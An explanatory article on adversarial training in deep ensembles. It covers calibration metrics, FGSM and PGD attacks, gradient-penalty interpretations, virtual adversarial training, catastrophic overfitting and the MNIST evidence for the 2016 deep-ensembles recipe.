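# Adversarial training in deep ensembles: smooth predictions, calibration and unfamiliar inputs

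## Predictive distributions, ensembles and adversarial examples

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several neural networks, each trained on the same task and data but from different random starting weights. The averaged prediction usually estimates uncertainty better than a single network's does. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed using ensembles this way and also training each network on adversarial examples in addition to the original data. Adversarial examples are inputs changed slightly to raise the network's loss, and training on them should keep predictions from changing abruptly near the training data. Researchers disagree about what this training adds to an ensemble.

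### What a classifier outputs

A classifier might label photographs of animals as cat, dog or horse. For each photograph x, it outputs three probabilities that sum to one. These form its predictive distribution, p(y|x), where y is the label. If the probabilities are 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for horse, the predicted label is cat, and the confidence, defined as the largest probability, is 0.7.

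Confidence ignores how the remaining 0.3 falls between dog and horse. Predictive entropy takes the whole distribution into account:

H = −Σ p(y|x) log p(y|x), summed over all labels y.

With natural logarithms, the predictive distribution for the photograph above has an entropy of 0.80. A distribution of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has an entropy of 0.11, and a uniform distribution over three labels has the maximum entropy, 1.10.

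It takes many predictions to check whether a classifier's confidence is appropriate. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, illustrate calibration with 100 predictions made at a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. If only 65 are correct, the classifier is overconfident at that level, and if 95 are correct, it is underconfident. A perfectly calibrated classifier's accuracy matches its confidence at every level.

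### Scoring the probabilities

A scoring rule assigns a number to a predictive distribution once the true label is known. Two such rules recur throughout the literature on ensembles. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is −log p(y|x) for the true label y. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the truth, with the truth coded as 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others:

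BS = (1/K) Σₖ (tₖ − pₖ)², where K is the number of labels and tₖ is 1 for the correct one.

Lower is better for both NLL and the Brier score. If the photograph shows a cat, the distribution 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 has an NLL of 0.36 and a Brier score of 0.047. If it shows a horse, the scores are 2.30 and 0.447. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) reverses the sign, so that higher is better, and does not divide by K. With ten labels, leaving out that division changes a Brier score by a factor of ten, which matters when comparing figures between papers.

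What makes these rules useful is a property that Gneiting and Raftery call strict propriety: on average, only the true probabilities obtain the best possible score. Suppose that among photographs with a certain blurry look 70% show cats and 30% show dogs. A classifier that outputs 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog on all of them has an average NLL of 0.61. Raising the 0.7 to 0.9 worsens the average to 0.76, and lowering it to 0.5 gives 0.69. Accuracy cannot separate 0.7 from 0.9, because the predicted label is cat either way and is right 70% of the time. In the terms of Gneiting and Raftery, accuracy is proper but not strictly proper: the true probabilities do reach the best score, and so do many false ones. (Where Lakshminarayanan and colleagues write "proper", their definition is that of the strict kind.)

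Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration directly. It groups predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/n) · |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|.

If 60 of 100 predictions have a confidence of 0.9 but an accuracy of 0.8, and the other 40 have a confidence and an accuracy of 0.6, the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

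A model can be accurate but badly calibrated. For example, three versions of the animal classifier could each label 90 of 100 test photographs correctly. Each version gives its predicted label the same confidence on every photograph and splits the remaining probability evenly between the other two labels.

| Version | Accuracy | Confidence | ECE | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 90% | 0.90 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.062 |
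| Overconfident | 90% | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.066 |
| Underconfident | 90% | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.107 |

The Brier score barely separates the first two rows, while NLL separates them clearly, because each of the ten errors has a loss of 5.3 in the overconfident version and 3.0 in the calibrated one. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) lists this sensitivity to very small probabilities as a drawback of NLL. It also notes that ECE is not a proper scoring rule and that a useless classifier can achieve a perfect value. If half the photographs show cats, 30% dogs and 20% horses, a classifier that outputs 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for every photograph has an ECE of zero. Its NLL of 1.03 is worse than any in the table. An improvement in ECE alone is therefore weak evidence that a training method has made predictions more informative.

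Real networks have shown the same split between accuracy and calibration. On CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 categories, Guo and colleagues compared a 110-layer network with a five-layer design from the 1990s. The deep network was more accurate, but its ECE was 16.53%, compared with 4.85% for the older one. They plausibly suggest that training keeps raising a large network's confidence even after the network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, because higher confidence can still lower the training NLL.

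Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw outputs (logits, the numbers before conversion into probabilities) by a single constant T, chosen to minimise NLL on held-out data. With T = 2, the distribution 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 becomes 0.52, 0.28, 0.20. The labels keep the same order, so accuracy does not change. Temperature scaling cut the ECE of the deep CIFAR-100 network to 1.26%. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) uses it as a control, to remove differences in overall confidence that can hide other differences between models. The same precaution applies when comparing training methods.

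### Averaging several networks

A deep ensemble consists of M networks, called members. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues train every member on the whole training set and vary only the random initial weights and the order of the examples. Since a network's loss has many local optima, different initial weights lead to different final networks. In the older practice, each member gets its own random resample of the data, which would leave it with only about 63% of the distinct examples.

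For classification, the ensemble's predictive distribution is the plain average of its members' distributions:

p(y|x) = (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(y|x).

An ensemble can produce the same average whether its members contradict each other or are each uncertain. Suppose one of two members outputs 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 for a photograph and the other outputs 0.05, 0.90, 0.05. Each is confident in a different class, and the ensemble outputs 0.475, 0.475, 0.05. It would output the same if both members split their probability almost evenly between cat and dog, each giving 0.475, 0.475, 0.05. Subtracting the members' average entropy from the ensemble's entropy separates the cases, giving 0.857 − 0.394 = 0.463 in the first and zero in the second. This difference is the disagreement between members. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues define disagreement as the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences (a standard measure of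 how far one distribution lies from another) from each member to the ensemble, which equals this difference multiplied by M.

Some tasks call for a number rather than a label, for example the animal's age. Each member then outputs a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ², which describe a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, and the training loss is the NLL of that distribution. The ensemble is a mixture of M Gaussians, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues summarise it by a single Gaussian with the mixture's mean and variance:

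μ\* = (1/M) Σₘ μₘ

σ\*² = (1/M) Σₘ (σₘ² + μₘ²) − μ\*².

If one member predicts 4 years and another 6, each with a variance of 1, the ensemble's mean is 5 and its variance is 2. Half of that variance comes from the members' own variances and half from the difference between their means.

### Small changes that raise the loss

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, to raise the model's loss. The limit, ε, is usually the most that any single coordinate may change. In an image, a coordinate is one colour value of one pixel.

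Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why such small changes can have large effects. A linear model multiplies each of n coordinates by a weight and adds up the results. If every coordinate moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total rises by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates. With pixel values between 0 and 1, ε = 0.01 and m = 0.1, the total rises by about 3. Adding that to one label's logit multiplies the label's odds against any other by more than twenty, although no pixel value has moved by more than a hundredth of its range. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in the same way.

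Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), follows directly:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(θ, x, y)).

Here ℓ is the loss, θ denotes the network's weights, and the gradient ∇ₓℓ gives the direction in which a small change to each coordinate raises the loss. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every coordinate by the full ε in that direction. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, an attack with ε = 0.25 made one network misclassify 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Such high confidence in wrong answers makes adversarial examples a problem for calibration as well as accuracy.

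A loss surface that curves can defeat a single large step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several small ones and recomputes the gradient each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(θ, xₜ, y)) ).

Here α is the step size, and Π clips each coordinate to within ε of its original value. With ε = 0.03, a pixel that starts at 0.50 can move between 0.47 and 0.53, so a step to 0.54 is clipped to 0.53. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different points, but with very similar losses. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find inputs with much higher loss. They acknowledge that the experiments cannot rule out isolated points where the loss is higher.

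Adversarial training uses an attack's output as training data, with the original labels. Mądry and colleagues write the ideal version as a minimisation over the weights of the expected worst-case loss within the limit:

min_θ E[ max_δ ℓ(θ, x + δ, y) ], with no coordinate of δ larger than ε.

FGSM approximates the inner maximum in one step and PGD in several.

### Two meanings of "out-of-distribution"

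*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) uses a broad definition, under which test data are out-of-distribution whenever their distribution differs from the training data's. This covers two situations that require different behaviour from a classifier.

A blurred or dark photograph of a cat still shows a cat. Under this kind of distribution shift, called covariate shift, a model should stay as accurate as it can, and its confidence should fall only as much as its accuracy does. If blur lowers accuracy from 90% to 60%, average confidence should drop to about 60%. The images still have correct labels, so NLL, the Brier score and ECE all apply.

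A photograph of a house number belongs to none of the classifier's three classes, so any class it predicts is wrong. *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset* (2024) observes that for such unknown classes, lower confidence always means better calibration. The ideal output gives each class a probability close to one third. Because there is no true label to score against, researchers look at predictive entropy and confidence.

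Ovadia and colleagues tested networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, on both distribution shift and unknown classes. They used 16 types of corruption at five intensities for the first test and photographs of house numbers for the second. A method can do well on one test and badly on the other. For example, halving every confidence would help on house numbers but make calibration much worse on clear photographs of cats. Anyone who claims that adversarial training helps "out of distribution" should therefore specify which test it passed and how it affected performance on familiar inputs.

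### The 2016 proposal and the dispute over it

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues put these pieces together in a three-part recipe:

1. Train each network with a proper scoring rule as its loss, such as NLL.
2. Use adversarial training to smooth the predictive distributions.
3. Train an ensemble and average its members' predictions.

"Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles" recommends an ensemble of five networks. Adversarial training is optional, and the paper recommends doing it with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and a perturbation size ε of 1% of each input dimension's range.

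The recipe is easy to confuse with the method in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017), which trains one model on adversarial examples made on other, fixed models. The reason for using other models also bears on the recipe. A network that trains on its own one-step attacks can lower its loss by bending the loss surface near the data, which weakens those attacks while stronger ones still succeed. Tramèr and colleagues found this in large image networks with an ε of about 6% of the pixel range. It may or may not happen at 1%, but low loss on FGSM examples does not by itself prove that a network is smooth around its training data.

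There are four views of the adversarial step. The first, closest to the original proposal, is that it complements the ensemble. Averaging accounts for uncertainty about which network is right, and adversarial training makes each network's predictions steadier around the training examples. The second is that averaging already brings most of the benefit, so the adversarial step is unnecessary extra computation. The third is that the step does harm by making the ensemble underconfident. The fourth is that training on attacks is reasonable, but the attacks have the wrong target. FGSM and PGD raise the loss on the correct label, whereas someone who relies on uncertainty needs protection against attacks that distort the uncertainty itself. This matters most in selective classification, where a system withholds its answer if uncertainty exceeds a threshold. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026)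 gives this view some support. It found that among adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers, higher accuracy under attack did not reliably come with uncertainty estimates that were better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

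## How adversarial examples smooth a predictive distribution

All four views concern a step that adds about two lines of code to an ordinary training loop. A short calculation shows how this step changes the predictive distribution and why the effect depends so heavily on ε.

### The training loop

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues train each member m, with weights θₘ, by repeating four operations:

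1. Draw a batch of training examples (x, y) at random.
2. Compute the loss ℓ(θₘ, x, y) and its gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓℓ(θₘ, x, y).
3. Form an adversarial example from each input: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓℓ(θₘ, x, y)).
4. Adjust the weights to lower the sum ℓ(θₘ, x, y) + ℓ(θₘ, x′, y).

Ordinary training skips the third operation and lowers only ℓ(θₘ, x, y). Members share no information during training, so they can train in parallel on separate machines. The attack uses each member's own gradient, so the recommended five members turn one photograph of a cat into five slightly different adversarial examples.

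The default ε is 1% of each input's range, so the attack moves a pixel value between 0 and 1 by 0.01. In a table of patients with ages from 20 to 90 and temperatures from 35 to 41 degrees, it moves each age by 0.7 years and each temperature by 0.06 degrees.

Adversarial training gives each perturbed input the label of the original, which Goodfellow and colleagues compare to asking a labeller who copies labels from nearby points. This is safe if no other class is close enough for the attack to reach, but it biases the network's confidence where classes are closer together.

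The weight update treats x′ as a fixed input. The sign function's derivative is zero everywhere except at zero, where it is undefined, so gradient descent does not account for how the attack would change with the weights. Training compensates by generating a new x′ each time an example comes up. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried perturbations with useful derivatives, such as small rotations of the input, and found that these regularised the network much less. They suspected that this was because such examples are easier to classify.

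Adding the two losses gives them equal weight. More generally, the training score is

α log p(y|x) + (1 − α) log p(y|x′).

Goodfellow and colleagues used α = 0.5 throughout because their first guess worked well enough. With α = 1, only the ordinary log-likelihood remains, which is a strictly proper scoring rule. (The workshop version of the deep-ensembles paper gives this case as α = 0, which contradicts its own formula.) With the adversarial term mixed in, the score is no longer guaranteed to be strictly proper, because it depends on predictions at two inputs that share one label. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues therefore base their claim of good calibration on experiments.

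### The loss for regression

The same loop works for predicting a number, such as an animal's age. The loss is then the Gaussian NLL of the member's predicted mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x):

ℓ = ½ log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x)) + constant.

To keep the variance positive, the network passes its second output z through log(1 + eᶻ) and adds a small minimum such as 10⁻⁶. Without a variance output, an ensemble can badly underestimate its uncertainty. On a dataset of songs and their release years, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained five networks on squared error alone and used the spread of their predictions as the uncertainty. Intervals meant to contain 80% of the test observations contained only 20%.

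Differentiating this loss shows that the attack tends to push the predicted mean away from the observed value. It also tends to lower the variance if the squared error is larger than the variance, and to raise it otherwise. Suppose an animal is 5 years old and the network predicts 4 with a variance of 0.5. The loss, leaving out the constant, is 0.65. If the attack moves the mean to 3.9 and the variance to 0.45, the loss rises to 0.95. Training on the attacked input then pulls the mean back towards 5 and increases the variance.

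### A penalty on steep gradients

Write gᵢ for the i-th coordinate of the input gradient ∇ₓℓ. For a small change δ, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ.

FGSM sets δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ), which turns each term of the sum into ε|gᵢ|. Hence

ℓ(x′) ≈ ℓ(x) + ε Σᵢ |gᵢ| = ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ₓℓ‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ is the L1 norm, the sum of absolute values. Every term is already as large as the limit allows, so no other permitted change raises the linear approximation further. The sum of losses in the training loop is therefore about 2ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ₓℓ‖₁.

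Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) state in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that, to first order, training on the average of the clean and FGSM losses equals ordinary training plus a penalty of ε/2 times the L1 norm of the gradient. If the attack instead limits the Euclidean length of δ, the penalty is on the Euclidean length of the gradient. Drucker and LeCun introduced that version in 1991 as double backpropagation, to improve accuracy on new data.

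For a classifier, ℓ = −log p(y|x), and so

‖∇ₓℓ‖₁ = ‖∇ₓp(y|x)‖₁ / p(y|x).

The penalty therefore measures how steeply the label's probability changes relative to its current value. A slope that could change the probability by 0.05 within the limit gives a penalty of 0.056 where the probability is 0.9, and 0.5 where it is 0.1.

Local smoothness can be measured by ε‖∇ₓℓ‖₁, which is, to first order, the most the label's log-probability can change within ε of the training input. If this product is 0.05 and the model assigns a cat probability of 0.70 to a photograph of a cat, that probability stays between about 0.67 and 0.74 under every permitted change.

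The bound also applies to the ensemble. The ensemble's probability is the average of its members' probabilities, so the L1 norm of its gradient is at most the average of the members' gradient norms. It can be much smaller if the members' gradients point in different directions, and this smoothing comes from averaging alone.

The bound applies only to the label's probability. For a photograph labelled cat, a network could output 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for horse, then swap the dog and horse probabilities on a neighbouring photograph without changing the loss. This cannot happen with two classes, because one probability determines the other.

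The bound also doesn't automatically extend from training inputs to test inputs. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that during training, gradient norms fell on the training data but rose on the test data, even though both sets came from the same source. They suggest that away from the training points, networks tend to revert to the gradients they had at initialisation. A network can therefore look smooth on every training example and still be steep even around a new photograph of a familiar class.

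The first-order argument itself holds up well in their experiments. They trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with explicit gradient penalties, one-step adversarial examples or seven-step PGD, and varied the strength of each method. Then they attacked the networks with PGD at 0.5% of the pixel range. Explicit penalties and their matching one-step attacks gave almost identical curves for gradient size, accuracy and vulnerability. Vulnerability closely tracked the average gradient norm, whichever training method was used. Penalising the L1 norm also reduced the Euclidean norm, so the choice of norm mattered little. The attack size is close to the 1% that deep ensembles use, so these tests are good evidence for treating the adversarial step as a gradient penalty.

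### A worked example

For example, suppose a logistic regression classifier with two labels and 100 inputs computes a logit z = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b and gives the true label a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Each weight is either 0.1 or −0.1, with some of each, and ε is 0.1. The logit for one training example is 3.

FGSM moves each of the 100 inputs by 0.1 against the sign of its weight. Each move lowers the logit by 0.01, so together they lower it by 1. A random-sign perturbation also moves every input by 0.1, but about half of the moves raise the logit and half lower it. The total change in the logit then has a standard deviation of 0.01 × √100 = 0.1.

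| Input | Logit | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0 | 0.953 | 0.049 |
| After FGSM | 2.0 | 0.881 | 0.127 |
| After a typical random change | 2.9 to 3.1 | 0.948 to 0.957 | 0.044 to 0.054 |

In this example, the input gradient of the loss has an L1 norm of (1 − 0.953) × 10, or 0.47, so the gradient formula predicts that the loss will rise by 0.047 when ε = 0.1. The loss actually rises by 0.078. The formula underestimates the rise because the loss curves upwards as the logit drops. With ε = 0.01, the predicted rise is 0.0047 and the actual rise is 0.0050, so the relative error falls from about 40% to 5%.

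The example also shows that a smooth prediction can be very confident. Doubling every weight and the bias raises the logit to 6. FGSM now lowers it by 2, to 4, so the probability falls from 0.998 to 0.982, a smaller drop than before. The penalty ε‖∇ₓℓ‖₁ shrinks from 0.047 to 0.005 even though the logit is twice as steep, because the probability curve is nearly flat at such high logits. Adversarial training therefore still rewards higher confidence on an example this far from the decision boundary, but it restrains confidence on examples that the attack can push across the boundary.

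Goodfellow and colleagues derived the general form of this behaviour. For logistic regression, FGSM finds the worst permitted change to the input exactly, and training on it subtracts ε‖w‖₁ from the correct label's logit inside the loss. L1 weight decay instead adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ outside the loss, so the penalty does not shrink as predictions become more confident. In their tests on handwritten digits, adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25, but a weight-decay coefficient of only 0.0025 on the first layer left the network stuck at more than 5% error on its training data.

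The effect of a given ε grows with the number of inputs, d. Goodfellow and colleagues' earlier linear argument held the size of the weights constant, so the effect grew in proportion to d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that standard initialisation shrinks the weights to roughly 1/√d, so the effect grows only with √d. (The weights of 0.1 above follow this rule, since 1/√100 = 0.1.) At the default ε of 0.01, FGSM would move the logit of such a linear unit by 0.55 for a 32 by 32 colour image and by 4.4 for a 256 by 256 one.

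They enlarged CIFAR-10 images to several sizes by copying pixels and found that the same growth persisted after training. Strong enough PGD training removed it. A default of 1% therefore does not smooth equally strongly on every dataset, and results on small images may not carry over to large ones.

### Why not a random direction?

In an experiment on handwritten digits, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that adversarial directions worked better than random ones. Random noise seems the more natural way to make a network insensitive to small changes, since it needs no gradient and resembles the noise of a real camera more than an attack does. Their ideal is to smooth along every combination of signs, but D inputs have 2ᴰ combinations, about 10³⁰ in the worked example, so training can cover only a few. A random combination might not raise the loss at all, while the adversarial one points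 where the loss rises fastest.

In the worked example, half of all random sign vectors lower the loss. Across all of them, the loss rises by only about 0.0002 on average, some 350 times less than under FGSM. The chance that a random vector lowers the logit by even 0.5, half of what FGSM achieves, is about three in ten million. Training on random changes would therefore barely reduce the slope in the steep direction. Training on the FGSM change reduces ε‖∇ₓℓ‖₁, which to first order limits the rise in loss for all 2ᴰ sign vectors.

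Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on networks for handwritten digits. Adding a random +ε or −ε to each pixel during training gave an error rate of 86.2% on FGSM examples, only slightly below the 89.4% of ordinary training. Adding uniform noise between −ε and +ε gave 90.4%. Adversarial training, in a larger network, reduced the error rate to 17.9%, but that network was still confident when it misclassified an attacked image, with an average confidence of 81.4%.

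These experiments measure resistance to FGSM, so a method that trains on FGSM examples has an obvious advantage. They do not show that random noise is useless for ordinary test images.

### Virtual adversarial training

The bound on the label's probability leaves the other probabilities free, and computing it requires a label. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, removed both limitations. Their method looks for the small change r that most alters the whole predictive distribution, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

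r\* = argmax KL[ p(y|x) ‖ p(y|x + r) ], with the Euclidean length of r at most ε.

The training loss is the ordinary NLL plus this largest divergence, averaged over the training inputs. If the predicted probabilities for cat, dog and horse change from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.069, so the method penalises a swap that the adversarial loss does not penalise.

Finding r\* takes more care than an FGSM step. At r = 0 the two distributions are identical and the divergence is at its minimum, so its gradient is zero and gives no direction to follow. Close to zero, however, the divergence is approximately ½ rᵀHr, where H is the matrix of its second derivatives. The worst direction is then the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue. The method approximates it in three operations:

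1. Draw a random direction d of length 1.
2. Move the input by a tiny multiple of d and take the gradient of the divergence there, which is roughly proportional to Hd.
3. Rescale that gradient to length ε and use it as r.

Multiplying by H stretches the part of d that lies along the steepest direction. More repetitions bring r closer to the eigenvector, but Miyato and colleagues found that one was enough.

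In the worked example, changing every input by 0.1 produces a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 1. Lowering the logit from 3 to 2 gives a divergence of 0.031, compared with 0.023 under the quadratic approximation.

The important difference for calibration is that adversarial training rewards confidence in the observed label throughout an input's neighbourhood, while virtual adversarial training rewards only consistency with the current prediction. Suppose a network outputs 0.5 for cat and 0.5 for dog on a photograph labelled cat, and the same on everything nearby. The virtual adversarial penalty is zero because the prediction doesn't change within the neighbourhood. The adversarial loss is 0.69, and training on it raises the cat probability at x′ as well as at x.

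Consistency alone is easy to achieve. Miyato and colleagues note that several standard methods can make a network very smooth by flattening it everywhere, which reduces its accuracy. A smoothness score is therefore hard to interpret without an accuracy figure.

Since the penalty needs no label, it can also use unlabelled images. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) compared the penalty with a version that uses random directions. With only 100 labelled digits and many unlabelled ones, the test error was 6.81% with random directions and 1.36% with virtual adversarial directions. The differences were much smaller with all 60,000 labels, where the error was 1.11% with no smoothing, 0.84% with random directions, 0.79% with the adversarial attack that limits the change to each coordinate and 0.64% with the virtual method.

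Random directions thus achieved more than half of the improvement on fully labelled digits, which is better than the logistic example would suggest. Miyato and colleagues explain the remaining gap by noting that the virtual method penalises the largest eigenvalue of the matrix H, while training with random directions penalises the sum of all its eigenvalues. If a network is steep along only one of 100 directions, a random change produces on average a hundredth of the divergence that a change of the same length along the steep direction would. Random changes do much better when the network is moderately steep along many directions.

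These figures are all error rates, so they do not show whether either method improves uncertainty estimates. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues regard the virtual method as complementary to their own and suggest using it to estimate uncertainty when many examples lack labels.

### One step or several

PGD could replace FGSM in the training loop without any other change. Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with seven steps of 2 units and an ε of 8, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. For handwritten digits, they used 40 steps of 0.01 and an ε of 0.3, on a scale of 0 to 1. They trained only on the attacked examples.

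The extra steps take a lot of compute because each one needs a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradient. FGSM adds little compute because one backward pass on the clean batch can supply both the weight gradient and the input gradient.

| Training method | Forward–backward passes per batch | For five members |
|---|---|---|
| Clean examples only | 1 | 5 |
| Clean and FGSM examples | 2 | 10 |
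| Virtual adversarial training, one repetition | 3 | 15 |
| PGD examples only, seven steps | 8 | 40 |

In return, PGD finds inputs that cause more errors than FGSM's. One of the CIFAR-10 networks that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, 56.1% after FGSM, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty. Testing it with FGSM alone would overstate its accuracy under attack by about ten percentage points. PGD training also requires a larger network. Their small networks sometimes predicted the same class for every image when trained with PGD, although they reached good accuracy when trained on clean images.

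The more serious problem with FGSM arises in training, where its single step can overshoot the point of highest loss. Suppose that the loss at distance t along the FGSM direction is 0.1 + t − 20t², which peaks at 0.1125 when t = 0.025. A step of 0.01 gives a loss of 0.108, close to the worst within that distance. A step of 0.06 gives 0.088, less than the starting loss of 0.1, so the adversarial example is easier than the original. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports such examples in networks trained with single-step attacks. A few appear while training still seems to be going well, and penalising them prevented the later collapse in the paper's experiments.

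That collapse is known as catastrophic overfitting. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked it in a network trained on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at an ε of 8/255, about 3% of the pixel range. Accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch (one pass through the training data), while the network still resisted FGSM. In a rerun with more frequent checkpoints, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11% within 100 batches, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. Over the same interval, the cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to zero, which means the two directions went from nearly matching to unrelated.

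The training loss barely reflected this. When Pan moved the weights in a straight line from a robust average of earlier weights to the collapsed ones, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while accuracy under PGD fell by roughly 70% of its starting value. A weak, three-step PGD attack also failed to reveal the collapse, because accuracy under it rose to 86% as the collapse happened. By the end, the FGSM examples were no longer hard for the network to classify, so it was in effect training on clean images.

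A deep ensemble member that collapsed in this way would keep a low adversarial loss and good clean accuracy, but its predictions would no longer be smooth. Averaging the members' predictions might not restore smoothness. In three of Pan's runs with different random seeds, the collapse came between epochs 19 and 21, which suggests that members trained with the same settings could collapse together.

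*SORA* (2026) lists several remedies, including random starting points for the FGSM step, larger random noise and step sizes that adapt to each example. Pan resets the weights to their running average whenever PGD accuracy on held-out images drops, but this works only with additional loss terms, not with plain FGSM training.

How much the problem affects deep ensembles depends on ε. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples with a large ε had no resistance to PGD. With a smaller ε, the loss was often close enough to linear for FGSM to find nearly the same examples as PGD. CIFAR-10 tests by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, with attacks at 0.5% of the pixel range, support this. The default ε of 1% is much closer to these conditions than to the 3% at which Pan's network collapsed, so the one-step attack is probably adequate at the default. Anyone who raises ε for stronger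 smoothing should compare each member's loss on held-out data under FGSM with its loss under PGD, using at least ten PGD steps.

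## The case for combining adversarial training with an ensemble

Proponents of adversarial training argue that an ensemble needs it in addition to averaging, because each part of the method corrects a weakness that the other parts do not.

### One remedy for each source of uncertainty

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues use the scoring rule, negative log-likelihood (NLL), to capture noise in the labels. NLL is lowest on average when a network predicts the true probabilities, even where similar-looking photographs show different animals. More data or more networks would not remove that noise.

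The ensemble captures uncertainty about the model. Where training examples are sparse, many different networks fit them equally well, but a single network's prediction doesn't show that other answers were possible. Five networks with different starting weights produce several of these answers, and averaging them gives a more spread-out prediction where they disagree. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues contrast this with Bayesian model averaging, which assumes that the true model is among the candidates, and they expect ensembles to do better when that assumption is false.

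Adversarial training makes each member's predictions smoother around the training examples. NLL measures a network's predictions only at those examples, so a network could give a cat probability of 0.95 to one photograph and 0.10 to an almost identical copy without raising its training loss. Averaging the members' predictions cannot remove such a sharp change if all the members share it.

The argument also requires the ensemble's members to stay different. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues cite Leo Breiman's bound on the error of random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees. The bound is lower when the trees are accurate and their predictions are weakly correlated. By that standard, adversarial training is worthwhile if it strengthens each member without making the members much more alike.

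In practice, the parts overlap. In one small experiment, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues added a sine wave to part of a smooth curve. Networks trained on squared error followed the wave, while networks trained on NLL treated this part of the true function as noise and predicted a higher variance there. As the researchers point out, it is impossible to tell from the data alone whether the wave is signal or noise, so a high predicted variance can also mean that a network has failed to fit part of the function.

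### Twenty points on a cubic curve

The simplest demonstration of the recipe uses 20 training points drawn from y = x³ with added Gaussian noise (standard deviation 3). Lakshminarayanan and colleagues plotted each method's predicted mean with a band of three standard deviations on either side. They concluded that learning the variance gives better uncertainty estimates than using the spread of networks trained on squared error, and that an ensemble improves on a single network, especially far from the training points. Neither conclusion concerns adversarial training, and they reported the results only as plots.

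Adversarial training has little effect here because, with ε at 1% of the input range, an attack can move each point by only 1% of that range to the left or right. The neighbourhoods of 20 points therefore cover at most about 40% of the range and extend only 1% beyond the outermost points. Any growth in uncertainty further out has to come from the ensemble or from how the networks extrapolate. The experiment is consistent with the proposed roles of the three components, but it supports only those of the scoring rule and the ensemble.

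### Handwritten digits

The main evidence for the adversarial step comes from MNIST. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers of 200 units each and combined them into ensembles of increasing size. They compared four methods:

- ordinary ensembles;
- ensembles trained with FGSM examples;
- ensembles trained with random sign vectors instead of the FGSM direction;
- Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units of a single network at test time and averages several passes.

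Accuracy, NLL and the Brier score improved as the ensemble grew, and improved further with adversarial training. FGSM examples also worked better than random sign vectors, so adding just any slightly altered copy of the data would not have done as well. Monte Carlo dropout did worse than the ensemble with adversarial training on every measure.

The experiment gave similar results with two hidden layers and with a convolutional network, so the benefit does not depend on one architecture. All three versions used MNIST digits, though, and the results appear only as curves, which makes the size of the benefit hard to judge. MNIST has 10,000 test images, so a network with a 1% error rate misclassifies about 100 of them, with a standard error of about ten images, or 0.1 percentage points.

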